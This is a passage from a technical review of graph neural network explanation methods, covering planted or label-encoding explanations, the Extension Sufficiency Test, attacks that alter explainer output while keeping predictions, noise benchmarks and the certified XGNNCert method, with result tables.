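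A planted explanation can also look convincing. In another experiment, the researchers coloured two patches of each digit image to indicate its class, and trained the models to highlight only the digit. GSAT's explanations matched the digit almost perfectly (F1 of 99%). But the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 3% when the patches had another class's colours, and to 9% when the digit was blacked out. It therefore relied on both the colours and the digit, although its explanations showed only the digit. Someone could use the same method to hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as a person's ethnicity. This requires control over training, which a company that sells access to its own model would have.

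### Why fidelity scores miss it, and a stricter test

Suppose red nodes are in the majority, so the explanation is the green node. If a tester keeps only that node, the red and blue counts are tied at zero, so the scorer selects green again and the prediction stays the same. The explanation then scores as sufficient on Fid−. If the tester deletes the green node instead, the classifier loses its signal and becomes uncertain, so the explanation scores as necessary on Fid+. Tests that delete only edges don't detect the problem either, because the model counts nodes.

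The proposed alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation $R$ and tries many versions of the graph that contain it:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, including the scorer, and $d$ is a distance between predictions. If the explanation is sufficient, removing any other nodes or edges should not change the prediction. Trying every $G'$ would take too long, so the test drops each remaining node with probability one half, does the same with the remaining edges, and repeats this 50 times. It reports the largest change in the prediction.

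The next table shows how many of GSAT's planted explanations each test rejected. All of these explanations are false, so higher is better. The swap test, from the earlier paper by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, replaces the rest of the graph with parts of another graph.

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 49% |
| Digits | 65% | 38% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
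| Mutagenicity | 21% | 5% | 70% | 99% | 94% |
| Sentences | 51% | 19% | 14% | 7% | 62% |

EST was the most consistent, though the swap test did slightly better on Mutagenicity. The swap test also rejected 35–93% of explanations that the researchers had built to contain everything relevant, which makes its high scores less impressive. EST rejected 1–7% of those. The paper also reports rejection rates for counterfactual fidelity, the measure that Chen and colleagues proposed. Under this measure, a larger change in output is a good sign, but the rejection rates rise with the size of the change, so they seem to be reversed.

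EST still missed half of the false explanations on RBGV, probably because many graphs have a clear majority. With 10 red and 12 blue nodes, a random draw overturns the blue majority about 42% of the time, so 50 draws are almost certain to show that the explanation is false, but with 20 red and 80 blue nodes, the chance per draw is less than one in a billion. More draws raised the rejection rate for false explanations only to about 65%.

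EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the model reacts to an unfamiliar graph. It doesn't penalise irrelevant content, so an explanation that includes the entire graph always passes.

### False explanations without an attack

Similar explanations appeared when Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained the models with their normal losses, using settings that encouraged small explanations.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
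|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | 59% | One red or one blue node (in one run) |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99% | 87% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing (in one run) |
| Digits | GSAT | 95% | 2% | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | Background |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 81% | 65% | Single atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84% | 0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83% | 4% | Emotional words |
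| Sentences | DIR | 83% | 50% | Punctuation and common words |

DIR falls outside the theorem but failed in a similar way when it could keep only 10% of each sentence. The SMGNN run on RBGV shows that a model can encode the label without two special nodes. It selected the green and violet nodes for one class and gave every node a score of zero for the other, so whether there was an explanation revealed the label. Fid− rejected none of that run's explanations, while EST rejected 99% of those for the class with selected nodes.

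These experiments show that such solutions can arise by accident, but not how often they do in practice. The researchers chose settings that favour small explanations and designed RBGV to contain an anchor set. GSAT's results on the digits show that training can also find an adequate explanation, although a user can't tell in advance whether it will. Tai and colleagues blamed redundant edges for disagreement between seeds, but smaller explanations are not automatically the remedy, since a strong size penalty can produce the failure seen in these experiments.

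### What a subgraph can express

For some rules, even a faithful subgraph reveals little about how the model makes its predictions. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2025), a formal analysis of such explanations, gives two definitions. A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph that produces the same prediction on its own. A prime implicant is a subgraph that guarantees the prediction no matter what else from the graph is added to it, and no smaller part of it does the same.

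Suppose a model compares the red and blue counts directly, and a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones. A single green node is a minimal explanation, because the prediction is still negative with no red or blue nodes. Any two of the red nodes form a prime implicant, because the graph's two blue nodes can't outnumber them. One red node isn't enough, since adding both blue nodes would change the prediction.

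Minimal explanations and prime implicants coincide when the label depends on whether the graph contains a certain motif, but differ when it depends on a comparison of counts, where the minimal explanation can be arbitrary. If EST could try every $G'$, it would pass all prime implicants and reject any minimal explanation that isn't one. But even a prime implicant in the count comparison is just two red nodes, from which a reader can't tell that the model compares red with blue. The 2025 analysis therefore proposes combining subgraphs with other forms of explanation, such as rules.

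### What applies to ordinary GAT weights

The theorem about hidden labels does not cover a GAT. It assumes a scorer with access to the whole graph, a classifier that receives only the filtered result, and a loss that allows or rewards a tiny explanation. A GAT does not separate scorer and classifier in this way, and its loss doesn't penalise attention weights. First-layer scores can't encode a count over the whole graph. Scores in later layers could reflect the label, but the classifier receives the full node representations, so it doesn't need the scores to encode the label.

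The objection to soft graphs doesn't apply to a GAT's attention weights either, because it concerns scores that represent the probability of keeping an edge, while attention weights are shares in a weighted sum.

The warning about plausibility does apply to GATs, because one that puts most of its attention on the expected edges may also depend on others, as the models with coloured digits did. A GAT's attention can probably be manipulated too, since Wiegreffe and Pinter trained language models to change their attention while keeping their predictions, but none of these papers tested this on a GAT.

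EST could also test an explanation made from attention weights by keeping the highest-ranked edges and silencing random sets of the others. Deleting those edges would also change the remaining weights.

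## Whether other explanation methods survive changes to the graph

Changing a few edges can also change a post-hoc explainer's output, even if the model's prediction stays the same. It is harder to establish whether attention is more or less stable than other methods, because most of the relevant studies leave out attention weights.

### Attacks that keep the prediction

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GNN that correctly flags a social media user as malicious. A good explanation would point to the user's links with other malicious accounts. An attacker then connects the user to some ordinary accounts. The GNN still flags the user, but the explainer may now give the new links as the reason, which casts suspicion on the ordinary accounts.

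Their attacker knows which edges the explainer currently selects and what loss it minimises, but not its internal parameters. The attack estimates which added or deleted edges would disturb the explanation most, under four constraints:

- It can change only a few edges: two in a molecule or a Reddit discussion, and ten in ogbn-products, a network of Amazon products that customers bought together.
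- It can't delete edges from the original explanation, since that would change the explanation trivially.
- The number of edges per node must keep almost the same distribution.
- The model must still predict the correct label.

A changed explanation is more suspicious here because the predicted label stays the same. When Hu and colleagues attacked a GAT on Amazon-Photo, by contrast, most of its predictions became wrong, so a faithful explanation had to change too.

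All the explainers in the experiment explained a trained GCN. The table shows the average share of the original explanation's edges that were missing from the new one. The explanations had 10 edges for MUTAG molecules and 25 for ogbn-products.

| Explainer | MUTAG, random edits | MUTAG, attack | ogbn-products, random edits | ogbn-products, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% | 21% | 42% |
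| PGExplainer | 45% | 65% | 8% | 36% |
| GSAT | 26% | 70% | 12% | 32% |

On MUTAG, two well-chosen edits replaced six or seven of the ten edges in the explanation. Two random edits replaced three or four, so the attack accounts for only part of the change. The neighbourhoods in ogbn-products averaged about 126,000 edges, so ten random edits can hardly have altered what the GCN relied on there. They still replaced a fifth of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations, which suggests that its search is sensitive to almost any disturbance.

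The edits also affected explainers that the attack had not targeted. On MUTAG, four other methods, including a gradient-based one, replaced 34.5–53.5% of their edges, compared with 11–18% after random edits.

As with attention weights, an explanation that changes while the label stays the same can still be correct. For example, an added edge may create another subgraph that is enough for the prediction. The share of replaced edges doesn't show whether this happened, but silencing the old and new edges in the altered graph would. The constraint also applies only to the label, so the model's confidence can change.

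### GXAttack and a shifting target

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) introduced GXAttack in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*. It searches for graph edits that change PGExplainer's edge scores while keeping the model's output similar, and it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the graph, the model and the explainer. They tested it on node classification with a two-layer GCN and seven artificial networks of about 60 to 1,000 nodes, in which the correct explanation is a house-shaped or circular subgraph.

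They measured explanation accuracy with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two sets share divided by the number in either set. The table gives the range of averages over the seven networks.

| Edits | Edges changed | Loss of explanation accuracy | Labels changed | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 3.3–7.0 | 0.09–0.27 | 0–0.2% | 0.09–0.16 |
| Random additions and deletions | 15 | 0–0.04 | 0.2–5% | 0.003–0.05 |
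| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.29–0.60 | 16–27% | 0.17–0.26 |

Rewiring reduced explanation accuracy most, but it changed so many labels that the drop is weak evidence about the explainer. GXAttack left almost every label unchanged, but it changed the probabilities by 9 to 16 percentage points on average, much more than random edits did, so the model's computation had still changed somewhat.

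The edits also reduced the accuracy of other explainers. These are results from single runs on three of the networks:

| Explainer | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 → 0.347 | 0.485 → 0.304 | 0.450 → 0.285 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 → 0.397 | 0.539 → 0.341 | 0.483 → 0.283 |
| GradCAM | 0.708 → 0.397 | 0.510 → 0.300 | 0.455 → 0.278 |
| Random edges | 0.170 → 0.096 | 0.135 → 0.102 | 0.128 → 0.100 |

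The last row is a problem for the study's conclusion. An attack can't mislead a method that picks edges at random, yet that method lost 44% of its accuracy on network 2, about the same proportion as the real explainers. Across six networks, the random method lost 21–44% and PGExplainer lost 30–46%.

Much of the loss may come from how explanations are scored. GXAttack can delete any edge, including edges of the correct explanation. It can also add edges, which can enlarge the neighbourhood from which an explainer selects the top 25% of edges as its explanation. If a neighbourhood has 24 edges and six are correct, a perfect explainer selects those six and scores 1. If the attack enlarges the neighbourhood to 40 edges, the explainer has to select ten, and its score falls to 0.6 even if it still ranks the correct six first.

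Two other results fit this reading. The cosine similarity between PGExplainer's explanations before and after the attack stayed between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means no change. When Li, Geisler and colleagues varied the weight on the part of the objective that targets the explanation from 0.000001 to 10, the drop in accuracy hardly changed. If misleading PGExplainer were the main cause of the drop, varying this weight should have changed its size.

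On most networks, the explainers lost a larger share of their accuracy than random edges did, so some of the effect probably reflects genuine instability. The results from Li, Pang and colleagues are better evidence of instability because they compare explanations of a fixed size with each other.

### Random noise in GNNX-Bench

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested explanations under ordinary noise rather than a deliberate attack. Using graph classification with a GCN, they added random edges between unconnected nodes and measured the Jaccard overlap between the old and new explanations.

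Adding edges reduced the overlap for every explainer. PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction, were the most stable. Both learn from many graphs and apply what they learned to a new one. GNNExplainer and CF², which fit a new mask to each graph, were less stable. Part of their instability does not come from the added edges, because two runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph had an overlap as low as 0.18 on a network of film actors. A fair measure of sensitivity to noise would subtract the disagreement between reruns.

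The overlap score does not measure whether the prediction changed. In another test, Kosan and colleagues found that explanations preserved the prediction less often on noisy versions of two molecular datasets, while on protein and film data some methods were unaffected. An explainer can therefore select different edges and still preserve the prediction just as often.

### Is attention less stable than the alternatives?

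Hu and colleagues cite *GNNX-BENCH* to argue that post-hoc explainers are less stable than FGAI. The comparison is not like for like:

- **Task and model.** *GNNX-BENCH* explains a GCN's labels for whole graphs, while the main FGAI experiments concern the labels that attention models give to single nodes.
- **Change to the graph.** The benchmark adds random edges. The FGAI experiments add new nodes with harmful features.
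- **Measure.** The benchmark compares small sets of selected edges. The main FGAI measure is a divergence averaged over every edge in the graph.

The two papers even score overlap on different scales. If two explanations of ten edges each share seven edges, the top-k overlap that FGAI uses is 0.70, but the Jaccard overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. Overlap also depends on how many edges are selected. The FGAI experiments select about half of a graph's edges, so even random selections would overlap by about half, whereas two random selections of 10 edges from 100 share only one on average.

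FGAI's formal conditions concern changes to the attention weights, so they can't be compared directly with a post-hoc explainer's response to an added edge either. Hu and colleagues defined the conditions this way partly because optimising the ranking against changes to the input would be difficult and computationally intensive.

A fair comparison would explain the same GAT with methods such as attention weights, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. It would use the same altered graphs for every method, keep only cases where the predicted probability barely changed, and select the same number of edges. The attacks and the benchmark described here don't include softmax attention. The molecular study by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues came closer, since it tested attention and gradient methods on the same alterations and kept the prediction fixed. But it measured only how much the explanations' accuracy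 changed, not whether they selected different atoms.

GSAT also learns a weight for each edge, so its results give a partial answer. It lost more of its explanation than the two post-hoc explainers on MUTAG and less on ogbn-products, so neither approach was consistently more stable. These differences are hard to interpret because Li, Pang and colleagues designed a separate attack for each explainer. GSAT's probabilities are also not softmax weights. Kosan and colleagues suggest that training the explainer together with the GNN could improve stability, since a post-hoc explainer never learns how the GNN responds to changes. The GSAT results give this idea little support, but they don't refute it, because GSAT was used here to explain a GCN that was already trained.

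### Certified explanations

Defences that work against known attacks may fail against new ones. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces XGNNCert, which guarantees that part of an explanation will survive any attack that changes up to a certain number of edges.

XGNNCert assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of 70 groups by default, using a fixed rule that depends only on the nodes' numbers. It then builds one subgraph per group. Each subgraph contains the graph's real edges from its group, plus an edge for every pair in about 30% of the other groups, whether or not the graph has that edge. An attack doesn't change these extra edges, so adding or deleting one edge in the graph changes only one subgraph.

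The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the majority decides the label. An ordinary explainer then scores the edges of each subgraph that received the winning label, and each of these subgraphs votes for its top 30%. The explanation is the $k$ real edges with the most votes.

Changing $M$ edges alters at most $M$ subgraphs. The winning class can therefore lose at most $M$ votes, and its closest rival can gain at most $M$. If the classes have $n_y$ and $n_b$ votes and a tie would go to the rival, the label is safe as long as

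$$M \leq \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

With 50 votes against 20, for example, the label survives any 14 changes.

The same reasoning applies to the explanation. Suppose it has six edges and at least two must remain. Up to four outside edges can then enter, so the guarantee fails only if a fifth outside edge overtakes the explanation's second-highest edge. If the second-highest edge has 30 votes and the fifth outside edge has 17, the gap of 13 is larger than $2M$ for up to six changes. The outside edges include any that an attacker could add to the graph. The full guarantee covers the smaller of the two limits, which is six changes in this example.

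On artificial graphs that contain a house-shaped subgraph, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two edges would stay in the explanation after an average of up to 6.2 changes to the graph. That is a lot of changes for graphs that average 15.6 edges, but two edges is not many to keep. Two random selections of six edges from such a graph would share 2.3 on average, though that average is not a guarantee for any single graph.

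The table shows accuracy without an attack, first for the ordinary methods (PGExplainer and a GCN) and then for XGNNCert. Explanation accuracy is the share of selected edges that are correct.

| Dataset | Explanation accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| House | 0.740 → 0.725 | 0.920 → 0.905 |
| Diamond | 0.745 → 0.729 | 0.965 → 0.935 |
| Wheel | 0.629 → 0.571 | 0.915 → 0.900 |
| Benzene | 0.552 → 0.468 | 0.758 → 0.723 |
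| Fluoride–carbonyl | 0.531 → 0.373 | 0.711 → 0.692 |

XGNNCert lowers prediction accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Explanation accuracy falls more on the two molecular datasets, by 8 and 16 points. Using more subgraphs generally strengthens the guarantee but can reduce accuracy further. XGNNCert also runs the explainer 70 times per graph. Its output depends on how the nodes are numbered, although renumbering them made little difference in tests on the molecules.

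Li and colleagues used their own earlier attack to change two edges that were not part of the explanation. XGNNCert then replaced at most 7.4% of its selected edges on any dataset, while V-InfoR, an explainer designed for damaged graphs, replaced 48–84%.

XGNNCert's explanations are stable, but they may not be faithful. An average house graph has 15.6 real edges to distribute among 70 subgraphs, so at least 54 subgraphs contain only filler. These subgraphs reflect the graph's nodes and their features but not which edges it has, and there are enough of them to form a majority in the vote. In one experiment, the researchers left out the filler, so these subgraphs had no edges. The vote still classified 90.0% of the house graphs correctly, compared with 90.5% with the filler. The label thus seems to depend very little on the edges, which makes it easy to protect from changes to them but also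 makes a list of edges a doubtful explanation of the label.

XGNNCert works with any explainer that scores edges, so averaged attention weights could replace PGExplainer. *ATEX-CF* (2026) describes XGNNCert as the first method with a certified guarantee for graph-level tasks. *ATEX-CF* itself uses attack techniques to find a few edges to add or delete that would flip a prediction, and presents those edits as the explanation. Extending XGNNCert to node classification, the usual setting for a GAT, would require a new way of dividing the graph. Every subgraph would have to include the node whose label needs explaining, and each changed edge would still have to affect only a limited number of subgraphs.
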